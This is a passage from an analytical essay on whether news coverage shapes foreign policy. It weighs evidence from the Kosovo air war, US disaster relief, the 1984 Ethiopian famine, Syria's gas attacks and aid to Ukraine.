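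Robinson therefore treated Kosovo as a case of non-intervention despite NATO's bombing, because the air campaign was meant to make Milošević accept NATO's terms and did not directly protect anyone from expulsion. Direct protection would have required ground troops or low-flying aircraft to attack Serbian units in the field.

He examined the coverage from 1 April to 26 May. The *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* ran more than 1,000 articles on Kosovo in those eight weeks, about 18 a day, which was more than twice their rate after the fall of Srebrenica. Kosovo led the CBS evening news almost every night. The coverage was sympathetic to the refugees throughout. In April the newspapers were also critical overall, arguing that bombing alone could not reverse the expulsions.

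The Clinton administration did not change its policy, and its spokesmen kept saying that the air war was working and that there would be no invasion. Senator John McCain, a Republican, tried to force a wider war with a resolution in Congress, but it failed around the end of April. General Wesley Clark, NATO's American commander, wanted to use attack helicopters to protect Kosovo's Albanians. The army sent Apaches to Albania, but Clinton never authorized their use in combat.

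Robinson compared this with his finding that coverage had helped push Washington into defending Gorazde in July 1995. He argued that coverage had been sympathetic and critical in both cases, but American policy had been uncertain in Bosnia and certain in Kosovo. Because only the certainty of policy differed, he concluded that it mattered more than how the coverage was framed.

Framing also differed, which weakens the comparison. CBS's coverage of the idea of a ground war was mixed even in April, and Robinson conceded that Clinton might have given way if television had been as critical as the newspapers. His 2002 book took fuller account of television and judged the pressure for a ground war "at best ambiguous". CNN, if anything, supported the air campaign. *Media Wars and Public Diplomacy* (2000) goes further, arguing that CNN and other Western channels consistently reproduced Washington's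 agenda and built public support for the war. On either account, Clinton faced critical newspapers but not the combined pressure from newspapers and television that the model requires.

Even the newspaper criticism may not have been independent pressure. Many people in Washington doubted in April that bombing would be enough, and the newspapers reported their doubts. After McCain's resolution failed and politicians stopped arguing, the coverage went from critical to mixed, although the refugees were still in the camps. Indexing would predict this, because it holds that journalists' criticism follows disagreement among politicians.

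Alexander Vershbow, then the American ambassador to NATO, called the CNN effect in this period "marginal" and said events in the war had driven policy. He thought some coverage had even helped the allies, such as reports about the Apaches, which put pressure on Milošević because he could not know that Clinton would never use them.

The two cases also differed in risk. In 1995 the United States threatened air strikes, while in 1999 the newspapers wanted it to consider a land invasion, which could have killed many American soldiers. Leaders who feared the body-bag effect had good reason to refuse whether or not they were certain. Robinson's rule that coverage can bring about air strikes but not ground wars would therefore explain the difference between Gorazde and Kosovo without reference to certainty.

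Clinton also refused to use Apache helicopters, which fly low enough for soldiers on the ground to shoot them down. Since the Apaches were air power, his refusal is weak evidence that the danger to American crews mattered more than whether they fought from the air or on the ground. But the explanation from certainty fits his refusal equally well.

Kosovo also shows a limit to Bahador's account. He says coverage can strengthen the arguments of leading members of Congress, among others. In April 1999 McCain publicly demanded a wider war, Clark asked for helicopters, and the newspapers made a similar case. The option was under discussion and had powerful supporters, but the policy did not change. Coverage may need an advocate in government to have an effect, but having one is not enough.

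### Is "policy certainty" more than a name for not changing?

Robinson needs evidence that the administration was certain of its policy in April, beyond the fact that it never sent troops. His evidence is that it "adhered to its certain policy line", which means that it did not change its policy. If a researcher identifies certainty this way, the finding that governments certain of their policy resist critical coverage is true by definition, whatever the newspapers printed.

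Another researcher could have found signs of uncertainty in the same weeks. Robinson's definition of uncertainty includes divisions among policy-makers in the executive. McCain does not count because he was a senator, but Clark was an American general whose request the White House refused. In the Bosnian case, Robinson took officials' arguments over the use of force as evidence of uncertainty. He may have been right to treat Clark's request as less important than those arguments, but he gives no rule for deciding how much disagreement counts as uncertainty.

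Bahador argues that disagreement is normal in any government because departments have different jobs and interests, and points out that Kennedy's advisers were divided even during the Cuban missile crisis. If he is right, no policy is ever completely certain, which leaves even more room for hindsight and makes such a rule look even more necessary.

There is also some anecdotal evidence that Clinton decided on a ground offensive in late May or early June, shortly before Milošević gave in. Robinson argues that coverage was unlikely to have been the reason, because by then it was mixed, after being most critical in April. That is a good argument, but if Clinton was ready to invade in early June, he may already have been wavering in April, whatever his spokesmen were telling reporters. The public record is equally consistent with his having been firm in April and changing his mind because the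 bombing had not worked.

The best defence of Robinson's model is that the administration had committed itself before the pressure began. On 24 March, the night the bombing started, Clinton said on television that he did not intend to send troops into Kosovo to fight a war. A researcher classifying American policy that evening would have called it certain, without knowing about the expulsions, the critical articles or McCain's resolution. The model would then have predicted that Clinton would resist the coverage in April, and he did. That prediction could have been wrong, since governments sometimes break such promises.

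This defence answers the charge that the argument is purely circular. It does not show that Robinson measured certainty well, because public statements are designed to hide private disagreement among officials. A public promise can also make officials firmer than they were before, because changing the policy would then be embarrassing. In that case, Clinton's speech may have mattered more than how sure he and his advisers were in March.

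Minutes of White House meetings from late March and early April 1999 would be better evidence. If they show that Clinton's senior advisers had agreed to rule out a ground war before the newspapers turned critical, Robinson classified the case correctly. If Albright or others were instead arguing for one and Clinton was undecided, then policy was uncertain and still did not change under heavy newspaper criticism. That would count only partly against the model, because television was less critical.

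One set of minutes would not solve the general problem, because a researcher who reads them today knows how the war ended. Researchers could avoid this by giving coders documents from many crises, cut off before the decision and with names and places removed. The coders would rate how united each government was, using a rule fixed in advance. If different coders gave similar ratings, and those ratings predicted which governments changed policy under critical coverage, certainty would be a real cause or at least a useful predictor. If the ratings predicted policy changes only when coders knew the outcome, the critics would be right.

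The sample would also need cases that separate a government's certainty from the expense and danger of the measure it opposes, such as a government firmly opposed to a cheap and safe measure. If heavy critical coverage often changed such policies, Clinton probably resisted in 1999 more because a ground war was dangerous than because he was certain about avoiding one.

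## Foreign disaster relief: where coverage has been shown to change decisions

Helping the victims of a foreign flood or earthquake costs a government far less than a war and rarely endangers its soldiers. If news coverage can change any decision about a foreign crisis, it should be able to change a decision about disaster relief. Disasters are also common enough for a natural experiment on the effect of coverage.

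Drury, Olson and Van Belle (2005), in *The Politics of Humanitarian Aid*, compared news coverage with American disaster aid from 1964 to 1995. They found that each additional *New York Times* story about a disaster was associated with about half a million dollars more in aid, and they estimated that this was a larger increase than that associated with 1,500 deaths. Scott, Bunce and Wright (2021), in *The Influence of News Coverage on Humanitarian Aid*, point out that this method cannot separate cause from effect.

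Eisensee and Strömberg, in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, got around this problem by looking at what else was in the news. They begin with two storms in India that each affected 40,000 people. The first killed 250 people in 1998, when there was little competing news. American networks covered it, and two days later the American ambassador declared it a disaster, which entitled the victims to relief. The second killed 278 people in May 1999, on the day a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta, a month after the Columbine massacre. The networks covered the shooting but not the storm, the ambassador made no declaration, and the victims received no American government relief.

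### Competing news as a natural experiment

Two storms could differ by chance, so Eisensee and Strömberg examined 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. They recorded whether the Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief, which it did in 19 per cent of cases. They also searched the evening news on ABC, CBS, NBC and CNN for coverage of each disaster, from two days before it to 40 days after. The networks covered roughly one disaster in ten.

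The study then needed what economists call an instrument, here something that changed a disaster's chance of coverage but had no other connection with whether the victims got relief. The Olympic Games are a good instrument because their dates have nothing to do with how badly people abroad need help. During the Games, the networks ran an average of 3.6 Olympic stories a day, which left less room for other news in a half-hour programme.

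Their other instrument is news pressure, the number of minutes a typical broadcast gave to its top three stories, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster. The average was just under eight minutes. On 3 October 1995, when a jury acquitted O. J. Simpson, the top three stories took 16 and a half minutes, and NBC reported nothing else.

The main analysis uses two equations:

news = b₁ × news pressure + b₂ × Olympics + controls + w

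relief = a × news + controls + e

Here "news" is 1 if a network covered the disaster and 0 if none did, and "relief" is 1 if the disaster received relief and 0 if it did not. "Olympics" measures how much the Games overlapped with the days when disaster stories usually air. The controls are the country, the type of disaster, the year, the month and, in some versions, the numbers killed and affected. w and e stand for everything else, including unrecorded suffering.

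The study estimates a, the change in the probability of relief that coverage causes. Comparing disasters with and without coverage would exaggerate a, because worse disasters have both more coverage and a higher e. The study therefore uses only the differences in coverage that the first equation attributes to competing news. This works if competing news affects relief only by changing how much coverage a disaster gets.

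The table gives the estimated effects of competing news in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Competing news | Change in chance of coverage | Change in chance of relief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One more minute of news pressure | −1.63 (0.41) | −1.19 (0.45) |
| Complete overlap with the Olympics | −10.8 (4.7) | −12.3 (5.2) |

Disasters that struck during the Olympic Games overlapped with them by about half, on average, on this measure, so they were on average about five percentage points less likely to make the news and six points less likely to receive relief. These differences are large because only a tenth of disasters make the news and a fifth receive relief.

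### An average of 16 points at most, but about 70 on the edge

Disasters that the networks covered were 29 percentage points more likely to receive relief than similar ones they ignored. Controlling for the numbers killed and affected reduced the gap to between 13 and 16 points. Even that probably overstates the average effect of coverage, because reporters and officials both respond to suffering that these numbers don't measure. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore treat 16 points as an upper limit.

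The instruments give a much higher figure. One more minute of news pressure lowered the chance of coverage by 1.63 percentage points and the chance of relief by 1.19 points. If the lost coverage caused all of the lost relief, then about 73 per cent of the disasters that dropped out of the news also lost their relief (1.19 divided by 1.63). The same calculation for the Olympics gives 114 per cent, which is impossible and shows how rough these estimates are. Using both instruments and controlling for the numbers killed and affected, coverage raised the chance of relief by an estimated 68 points.

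The 68-point estimate applies only to marginally newsworthy disasters, which the networks report on a quiet day and drop on a busy one. For many other disasters, coverage doesn't affect whether relief is sent. The United States would have sent relief after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami whatever the networks showed. At the other extreme, the database includes events that killed as few as ten people, and many of these would have received nothing even with coverage.

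Suppose that 100 disasters strike. The estimates imply that about 14 of them would be covered in the quietest period in the data but not in the busiest. If coverage decides whether 68 per cent of those 14 receive relief, it changes the outcome for nine or ten disasters. Even if it made no difference to the other 86, its average effect over all 100 would be nine or ten points, which is below the ceiling of 16.

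The estimate of 68 points is also imprecise. Its standard error is about 25 points, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 18 to 118. A probability cannot rise by more than 100 points, so for disasters where the decision to send relief could go either way, the effect of coverage could be anything from modest to decisive. We can be fairly confident that the effect is above zero but much less confident that it is close to 70 points. In the 2,926 cases with complete figures for deaths and people affected, the estimate was 63 points with a standard error of 33, so the 95 per cent interval includes zero.

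Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that a disaster at the busiest time for news must kill about six times as many people as one at the quietest time to have the same chance of relief. A disaster during the Olympics must kill about three times as many as one on an ordinary day.

### Could competing news affect relief in some other way?

The most serious objection is that big stories distract officials as well as journalists. An embassy dealing with a war or a terrorist attack may neglect a flood whether or not television covers it. News pressure would then reduce relief directly, and the study would be wrong to attribute the whole reduction to lost coverage.

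The Olympics are less open to this objection, since most Games demand little of an ambassador. The Summer Games of 1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984 did raise political issues, but the effect of the Olympics on relief was just as strong when those Games were left out. Another check excluded the one-third of each year's disasters with the highest news pressure, because a slow news week is unlikely to make officials more generous unless it brings more disasters into the news. The estimated effect of coverage in the remaining cases was 85 points, but the standard error rose to 46, so this check is only weak evidence that coverage increases relief.

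News pressure might also be misleading if disaster stories themselves changed the time given to the top three stories. Recalculating it without the days on which any disaster story aired barely changed the results. The study also did not find that disasters were more or less deadly when news pressure was high or the Olympics were on.

The instruments move coverage only a little, which weakens the evidence. Economists often want a score above 10 on a standard test of instrument strength. The two instruments together scored about 11 in the main versions and 6 in the cases with complete figures. A low score makes both the estimate and its stated margin of error less reliable.

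The study is therefore strong evidence that coverage changed some relief decisions, but it does not show how many. It also measures only whether officials declared a disaster. The sums involved were small for the American government. For most of the period a declaration let the ambassador spend up to $25,000, and officials decided later whether to send more. The office's whole appropriation, excluding food, was $20 million in 1989 and $220 million in 2000, according to Wilson Quarterly's *A World in Crisis*.

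### Which victims the networks ignored

If coverage brings relief, the networks' preferences affect who gets it. The networks covered 33 per cent of earthquakes and 30 per cent of volcanic disasters, but only 4 per cent of droughts, 3 per cent of food shortages and 2 per cent of epidemics. The Center for Disaster Philanthropy's *The Politics of Disaster Coverage* describes a 2015 review that found the same preference for sudden, destructive and telegenic events over slow ones.

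Eisensee and Strömberg calculated how many people each type of disaster must kill to have the same chance of coverage as a volcano that kills one. Their introduction gives 40,000 for drought, but their detailed results give 38,920 for food shortages and only 2,395 for droughts. The food shortage figure is based on 38 cases, and changing the underlying estimate by one standard error would make the ratio about five times larger or smaller. Coverage clearly favors volcanoes over food shortages, but the exact ratio is too uncertain to rely on.

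A disaster in Africa must kill about 45 times as many people as one of the same type in Europe to have the same chance of coverage, and a disaster in the Pacific must kill about 91 times as many.

The office responded to 30 per cent of droughts and 21 per cent of earthquakes, although the networks were eight times as likely to cover an earthquake. Droughts in the data killed far more people on average, which was presumably enough for officials to send relief without television coverage. Coverage made a difference when the need alone did not determine whether the office responded.

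The authors write that the extra relief for volcano and earthquake victims comes at the expense of people in epidemics and famines, but they did not test this. Their data show which disasters received relief, not whether the money was taken from relief for other disasters.

### What aid officials told interviewers

Eisensee and Strömberg could not tell how coverage led to relief. Viewers might have lobbied their representatives, politicians might have wanted good publicity, or officials might have taken a news story as a sign that the public cared. In 2019 and 2020, Scott and colleagues asked people who make such decisions, interviewing 30 senior officials at 16 large donors (15 national governments and the European Commission). Together these donors supplied more than 90 per cent of the money for UN humanitarian appeals in 2020.

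More than half of the officials said that intense coverage had at times led their department to give more emergency aid. Four others had not experienced this but thought it plausible, and only three thought it impossible. Nieman Lab's *New research shows how news coverage influences countries' emergency aid budgets* (2022), a summary by the same researchers, quotes an official on the 2020 Beirut explosion. Lebanon was too rich for that donor's small aid budget, but media interest led the department to make an early and "reasonably sized contribution".

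The pressure usually came through politicians. A big story prompted questions in parliament, letters from the public and messages from ministers, and officials felt they had to announce something within a day or two. One described a minister who announced a contribution within hours of an earthquake, before anyone knew where the money would go. Officials attributed some of this to ministers' career ambitions. The officials paid most attention to national television, newspapers and radio, because those reach voters. Foreign channels such as CNN mattered mainly when the national media picked up their stories, and social media mattered little.

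These answers differ from Robinson's account of military intervention in two ways. The officials said the amount and suddenness of coverage mattered more than its content, and they did not think a government had to be divided or unsure of its policy for coverage to influence it. Robinson's conditions may matter less here because coverage of disaster victims is nearly always sympathetic and a government can send a few million dollars without changing any policy.

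The officials said coverage did not affect their annual aid budgets, which make up 70 to 90 per cent of the money. Journalists and voters rarely notice these budgets. Officials have months to prepare them, so they can gather evidence of need and talk to the minister's staff before anyone objects. Some donors also pay in advance into the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund, so when a crisis reaches the news, a minister can say that the country is already helping.

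Most donors also set aside money each year for "forgotten crises". The European Commission reserves 15 per cent of its humanitarian funding for them, and low media coverage is one of the four criteria in its index of forgotten crises. A lack of coverage can therefore bring a crisis more money. Officials justified setting this money aside by assuming that news coverage influences other governments, but they denied that it influenced their own annual budgets. If they are all right about their own budgets, the bias they are correcting for does not exist, and they may be creating a new bias towards crises with little coverage.

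The interviews are better evidence that coverage influences emergency aid than that it doesn't influence annual budgets. Almost all the officials thought that aid should follow need, and one said that admitting media influence on the record would be "career limiting", so they had little reason to invent such influence and good reason to play it down. The researchers promised anonymity, which probably made the officials franker but ruled out comparisons between countries. They also spoke to only about two people per donor and did not check the answers against spending.

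Written policies support part of what the officials said. New Zealand's humanitarian policy, for example, treats media interest lasting more than 48 hours as a sign of significant public interest in a sudden emergency. There is some evidence against the officials' account of annual spending. Scott and colleagues cite an earlier study in which each additional article in *Le Monde* was associated with $66,640 more in French aid. That study mostly concerned long-term development aid, which officials also plan in advance. But the finding is a correlation and has the same weakness as the American figures for *New York Times* stories.

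### The Ethiopian famine of 1984

On 23 October 1984 the BBC broadcast a report by Michael Buerk and the cameraman Mohamed Amin on the famine in northern Ethiopia. The next day the British foreign secretary, Geoffrey Howe, told the House of Commons that Britain would give £5 million. Robinson later called the famine a seminal case of the CNN effect. Franks (2015), in *From Pictures to Policy*, used British government files to find out what had changed.

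The government already knew most of what the report showed. The American embassy in Addis Ababa had warned Washington in April that the situation could become very serious. British diplomats had urged senior figures to visit, and charities had passed on what their staff were seeing. On 8 October, Malcolm Rifkind, a junior minister, wrote to colleagues about extreme food shortages. Senior ministers had not acted on any of this, but the television report prompted them to act overnight.

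Officials then set up an Ethiopian Drought Group that met twice a day. Within a week the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, was receiving 200 letters a day about the famine. Howe's announcement came before most of those letters could have arrived, so ministers must have anticipated the public's reaction.

Thatcher wanted the Royal Air Force to fly in food, although neither the Ethiopian relief commission nor the charities working there had necessarily asked for this. Her office told the defence ministry and the overseas aid department to settle the cost between them, and they quarrelled over it. Franks found that the government provided almost no new money and no long-term assistance. A minister had to apologise to MPs for presenting an old commitment as new, and a parliamentary committee with a Conservative chairman criticised the government's stinginess.

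The Cold War helps explain the limits. Ethiopia had a Marxist government with Soviet military support, and British ministers did not want to strengthen it. An airlift let them help the hungry, please voters and embarrass the Soviet Union, which was sending mainly weapons.

In Gowing's terms, the response was tactical at most. Franks concludes that public policy did not really shift, and she is right about aid policy as a whole. But the report changed when Britain acted and where it spent existing money, and food delivered in November can save people who would die before a better policy arrived the following year. Because there was no new money, other recipients may have received less. Coverage had a larger and more lasting effect on private giving, through Band Aid's charity record and the growth of aid organisations.

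Franks gives a later example of how coverage affects donations. In late 1999 a cyclone flooded the Indian state of Orissa, where the authorities restricted journalists' access. A joint appeal by British charities raised £7 million. A few months later television showed helicopters lifting people from treetops in Mozambique, and a similar appeal raised more than £30 million. India does not usually ask for foreign help, which may also have put donors off. The British government also sent helicopters to Mozambique at great expense, but they arrived too late to be much use. Paying for helicopters from neighbouring South Africa would have made more sense.

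### Preparing for the next disaster

In Ethiopia the warnings came months before the pictures, but the government acted only after they were shown. In *Does Media Coverage Affect Governments' Preparation for Natural Disasters?*, Magontier (2020) studied whether coverage can also make governments act before a disaster. He counted the projects that American local governments proposed between 2010 and 2018 to protect people from storms, such as shelters and stronger buildings. A federal programme pays up to 75 per cent of their cost after the president declares a disaster in the county.

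Like Eisensee and Strömberg, Magontier had to find differences in coverage that were unrelated to need. A local newspaper writes more about a storm if the storm hits a large share of its readers. He therefore compared postcode areas in the same county according to how closely the storm's path matched the area where their newspapers sold. He argues that this match is due to chance, because a storm's path does not depend on newspaper markets.

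In places hit by a storm, a typical increase in coverage (one standard deviation) raised the number of projects by 54 per cent. Where coverage was low, local governments did not start projects after a storm, even though the federal government would have paid most of the cost.

Magontier's explanation is that preparing for a disaster reveals the danger. Buyers can infer from a new flood wall that the area floods, so a local government that wants to protect house prices may prefer to do nothing. Once newspapers have reported the storm, buyers already know about the danger and find the wall reassuring. In his model of two towns with the same risk, both prepare if the share of people who know about the risk is greater than 1/(2 − α), where α is the share who already live there. If half of the people are residents, the threshold is two-thirds.

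His other results fit this explanation. Heavier coverage reduced house sales by almost 2 per cent, and it increased visible construction more than it increased less visible measures, such as buying up land. But a storm that hits most of a newspaper's readers may also do more damage nearby, and voters may learn from the same articles that federal money is available. Magontier doubts that voters are the reason, because earlier research found that they reward relief more than preparation.

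Inquirer Technology's *Strong media coverage of natural disasters encourages policy change* (2020) describes another study, which linked policy changes after 15 American weather disasters to deaths and media coverage. Because it includes so few cases, the study is much weaker evidence that coverage caused the changes.

Magontier's results show that coverage of one disaster can make governments prepare for the next. But all of this preparation came after a storm had struck, so the results do not show that coverage of a forecast would make governments prepare for a danger nobody nearby had experienced.

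### Cheap, safe responses leave more room for influence

Livingston ordered eight kinds of military operation by their likely cost and risk, from conventional war down to delivering aid with the consent of everyone in control on the ground. He thought it highly unlikely that coverage alone could take the United States into a conventional war, but he did not rule this out for a limited humanitarian operation imposed by force. His ordering suggests that coverage has more influence when the response is cheaper and safer.

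Livingston did not extend this pattern to the cheapest operations. He thought coverage was unlikely to influence aid operations that all sides accept, and expected them to attract little sustained coverage. But the 1994 operation for the Rwandan camps, which he put in this group, attracted a great deal. Eisensee and Strömberg's results also suggest that he underestimated the influence of coverage on cheap operations, though they studied civilian relief and he was writing about military operations.

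Most of the other evidence fits this pattern. Coverage probably influenced disaster declarations that cost $25,000 and emergency grants of a few million dollars. It plausibly influenced threats of air strikes, though this is uncertain, and there is no good example of it making a government fight a ground war. James Hoge, then editor of the journal *Foreign Affairs*, said in 1995 that television news had "a tactical effect from time to time, but not a strategic one", and mainly on humanitarian questions.

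Low cost may not be the only reason coverage changes these decisions, since cheap decisions are also usually quick and need few people's approval. An ambassador could declare a disaster alone, within days, while the story was still in the news. Annual aid budgets put no soldiers at risk either, but they take months and involve many people, and officials say that coverage does not affect them. Inexpensive measures can also have political drawbacks. Long-term aid to Ethiopia would have helped a Soviet ally, and British ministers refused it despite enormous coverage. Storm shelters can frighten away house buyers, but local governments did build them once newspapers had made the danger public, because there was no longer anything to hide.

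## Syria and Ukraine: constant images and limited intervention

Television crews could not reach the marshes of southern Iraq in 1991, but twenty years later many people under attack had cameras in their phones. Syria's civil war grew out of protests in 2011. Kidnappings, executions and visa refusals kept most Western broadcasters away from the front lines, but activists filmed the bombing of their own streets and posted the footage online. If coverage rarely moved governments in the 1990s because there was too little of it or it came too late, it should have had much more influence in Syria.

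*Syria & the CNN Effect* (Doucet, 2018) compares how two American presidents responded to gas attacks. Doucet, the BBC's chief international correspondent, had reported from Syria and interviewed several of President Obama's senior advisers.

### Two gas attacks, two presidents

In August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed more than a thousand people in Ghouta, a rebel-held suburb of Damascus. The United States concluded that President Bashar al-Assad's forces were responsible. Obama had called the use of chemical weapons a "red line", and at first he favoured targeted air strikes. On 31 August he announced that he would ask Congress for permission, knowing that Congress was sceptical. Russia then brokered a deal for Syria to give up its declared chemical weapons, and the strikes never happened.

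In April 2017, another gas attack killed men, women and children in the village of Khan Sheikhoun. President Trump said it "had a big impact on me". Sixty-three hours after the attack, he ordered dozens of cruise missiles fired at a Syrian airfield, the first time the United States had directly attacked Assad's military.

The political scientist Daniel Drezner's explanation was that Trump's heavy viewing of cable news left him more open to the CNN effect than any other president. Obama made a point of not watching television, but the pictures still reached him. Ben Rhodes, one of his closest advisers, recalled that film of children suffering from sarin "was on his mind", and on 10 September Obama asked members of Congress and the public to watch the videos. The pictures gave both presidents a reason to strike, so something else must explain their different decisions.

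Obama faced obstacles that Trump did not. The British Parliament had just voted against joining the strikes, and John Kerry, the secretary of state, told Doucet that the vote had a "profound impact". David Cameron, the British prime minister, blamed the result on the memory of the faulty intelligence used to justify invading Iraq. A White House lawyer told Obama that he had the authority to act alone, but reminded him that as a candidate he had wanted presidents to get Congress's backing. Most polls showed clear majorities against missile strikes, and Gallup found less support than for almost any intervention it had asked about in 20 years. Obama also kept asking how an intervention would end.

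Trump's advisers thought that Obama's retreat had weakened American deterrence. They offered Trump a strike big enough to send a signal without risking a wider war. He was nearing his hundredth day in office and wanted a success, and he reportedly kept saying how weak Obama had looked in 2013. Doucet reports the view that Trump exploited the pictures more than he responded to them.

That view is hard to reconcile with what Trump and his officials had said before the attack. In 2013 he had repeatedly posted "Do not attack Syria", and a week before Khan Sheikhoun members of his administration said that removing Assad was not a priority. He changed his mind within three days of the attack. The pictures may have been the reason, but American intelligence would have told him about a sarin attack even if nobody had filmed it. As after the Račak massacre in Kosovo, the response came too fast for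 public pressure to have built up.

Robinson's model fits the 2013 decision fairly well. Obama's cabinet was divided, so coverage could have tipped the argument, but it was not framed in a way that would do so. A Pew Research Center study that Doucet cites found that American cable channels gave the largest share of their Syria coverage to the debate over military involvement. Humanitarian stories made up 6 per cent of the coverage on Al Jazeera America and less on the other channels. Another study, of three leading Western newspapers, found that none campaigned steadily for any kind of military intervention. Anne Patterson, who ran the State Department's Middle East bureau, nevertheless remembered the mainstream media as "almost uniformly critical" of Obama on Syria. These accounts are compatible, since journalists can fault a president without agreeing on what he should do instead. Doucet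 gives no comparable count for 2017, so it is unclear whether the model would have predicted Trump's strike.

The strike changed very little. Smaller chemical attacks continued. The White House said it would not tolerate barrel bombs, which Syrian aircraft were dropping on towns, but did nothing about them. Trump cancelled the CIA's programme to arm the rebels and went back to the policy of Obama's last years, which concentrated on defeating the extremist group Islamic State. Doucet called the strike a one-off, but the United States, Britain and France bombed Syria in April 2018 after another gas attack. That operation did not change the course of the war either. Intervention in Bosnia had also usually gone no further than limited air power.

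### Pressure without a policy

Obama's advisers thought that the steady flow of pictures mattered more than any single atrocity, because it kept their attention on Syria. They said they spent more time on it than on any other foreign issue. Robert Malley, who coordinated Middle East policy at the White House, described an extreme form of the accelerant effect. He said the interval between an event and knowledge of it, in which officials could once think and plan, "simply doesn't exist anymore".

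Having so much video also created doubt. Rhodes said that his colleagues needed time to find out which videos were real, and that the Russian and Syrian governments meanwhile put out their own images and explanations. In 2016 a photograph of Omran Daqneesh, a dazed five-year-old sitting in an ambulance in Aleppo, spread worldwide. Kerry took a copy into his talks with the Russian foreign minister. Russian, Chinese and Syrian state media dismissed it as propaganda.

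Even images that reached senior officials could fail to bring about military intervention. A Syrian defector known as Caesar smuggled out photographs of atrocities, and US Secretary of State John Kerry and the French foreign minister saw them. An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (2022) puts their effect at "zero". That is fair for military intervention but too harsh overall, since Congress named a 2019 law imposing sanctions on Syria after Caesar.

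Some of the advisers blamed the pressure for a policy that failed. Obama doubted that former doctors, farmers and pharmacists could defeat a well-armed state, yet he approved the covert programme to arm and train them. It reportedly cost a billion dollars a year. One official said that training rebels allowed the government "to point to something". This is the motive Gowing associated with cosmetic responses, but this response put weapons into a civil war. Several officials said, using the same phrase, that American policy did just enough to keep the war going and not enough to end it.

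Former officials have a reason to blame outside pressure for a failed programme. They also said the pressure came from Congress, foreign allies and most of the cabinet. Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, and David Petraeus, then head of the CIA, had argued in 2012 for arming the rebels, so the programme had powerful advocates regardless of news coverage.

There were camera phones all over Syria, but several officials could name only one battle in which cameras had made a difference, and it was one that professional crews could film. In 2014 Islamic State attacked Kobani, a Kurdish town just inside Syria, and television crews filmed the fighting day after day from a hillside across the border in Turkey. Philip Gordon, an adviser to Obama, said that the United States acted there partly because Kobani "raised more questions than anonymous villages no one was watching". The American military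 was also looking for local forces to fight Islamic State, and already valued the Kurds in Iraq.

### Arms for Ukraine, but no soldiers

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and American television covered it as heavily as if the United States were at war. The figures below come from Andrew Tyndall, who has timed the evening news on ABC, CBS and NBC since 1988, and were reported in Responsible Statecraft's *Networks covered the war in Ukraine more than the US invasion* (2022).

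| Month | Minutes on the three networks | Main event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 1990 | 1,208 | Iraq invades Kuwait |
| April 1999 | 565 | NATO bombs Serbia |
| April 2003 | 455 | American forces fight in Iraq |
| August 2021 | 345 | American forces leave Afghanistan |
| March 2022 | 562 | Russia fights in Ukraine |

Tyndall was struck by how little of the coverage came from Washington. Reporters worked from Kyiv and largely told the story as Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, saw it. Nagy-Béni (2025) finds that images of the war in American and European online news emphasise human suffering, which is the content Robinson's model requires.

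Ukraine's allies sent weapons and money and imposed sanctions on Russia, but they sent no combat troops and refused to enforce a no-fly zone, which would have meant shooting down Russian aircraft. President Biden had said in December 2021 that sending American soldiers to defend Ukraine was "not on the table", so the policy was firm before the coverage began, and the coverage did not change it, as the model predicts. But Russia has nuclear weapons, and fear of a war with Russia would explain the refusal just as well as the firmness of the policy does. Clinton's refusal to send ground troops into Kosovo is ambiguous in the same way.

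At the beginning of April 2022, Ukrainian troops retook Bucha, a town near Kyiv, and found dead civilians with their hands bound. On 4 April the American national security adviser announced new sanctions, according to Axios' *Bucha horrors make U.S. and EU reconsider options to hit Putin* (2022). The Free Speech Center notes that the United States and Britain cited Bucha as the reason for doing more. Israel, which had avoided taking sides, condemned the killings as a war crime.

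The Carnegie Endowment (2022) correctly predicted that week that Bucha would strengthen the moral case for arms and sanctions but would not bring other countries into the fighting. By its count, the number of countries sending Ukraine defence equipment had already risen from three to thirty-five, so the pictures from Bucha cannot explain the decision to arm Ukraine. They may explain the timing of one round of sanctions, although governments were already tightening sanctions every few weeks and could also have used Bucha to justify the next step.

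The decision to arm Ukraine is harder to assess, because the invasion and the enormous coverage of it began on the same day. But allied governments gave very different amounts and kept giving for years, so their contributions can also be compared across countries and over time.

The St. Louis Fed's *Determinants of Foreign Aid to Ukraine* (2026) compares what 41 countries gave Ukraine between 2022 and 2025 as a share of their economies. European countries gave 0.77 per cent of a year's output on average, and the others 0.18 per cent. Denmark gave about 3 per cent. In the paper's statistical model, whether a country was in Europe and whether it was an American ally accounted for 61 per cent of the variation. People in all 41 countries could see pictures of the war, so the pictures alone cannot explain these differences. However, the analysis does not measure coverage, and Europeans may have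 seen more of the war on their news. One would also expect geography and alliances to matter if governments were worried mainly about Russia.

### When the coverage fell

The second comparison, over time, is stronger evidence against the CNN effect. Oare (2024), in an opinion piece calling for more attention to Ukraine, pointed to a steep drop in coverage on four major news networks and a year-long decline in Google searches. A $60 billion American aid package was stuck in Congress at the time, but it passed that April even though coverage had not returned to its 2022 level. In June 2025, The Washington Times (2025) reported that major Western publications were running more than three times as many stories about the American and Israeli strikes on Iran and Iran's retaliation as about Ukraine.

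European governments gave more in 2025. According to Kiel Institute's *Ukraine support after 4 years of war* (2026), European military aid was 67 per cent above its average for 2022 to 2024, and other European aid was 59 per cent above. At the end of the year the European Union agreed on a loan of €90 billion. Europeans were making up for the United States, which had stopped giving, but total military aid still fell 13 per cent below the earlier average. The update of Kiel Institute's *Ukraine Support Tracker* through June 2026 reports almost €11 billion more from the new European loan in May and June, though financial and humanitarian aid remained well below the previous year's level.

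The American halt followed a change of president, and the coverage seems to have moved with the government, as indexing would predict. Media Bias Detector (2025), a project at the University of Pennsylvania, found that the Associated Press, the *Wall Street Journal*, *USA Today* and CNN published more right-leaning material on the war after Trump's inauguration than before. Its figures stop at the end of February 2025, so they cover only the first weeks of the change.

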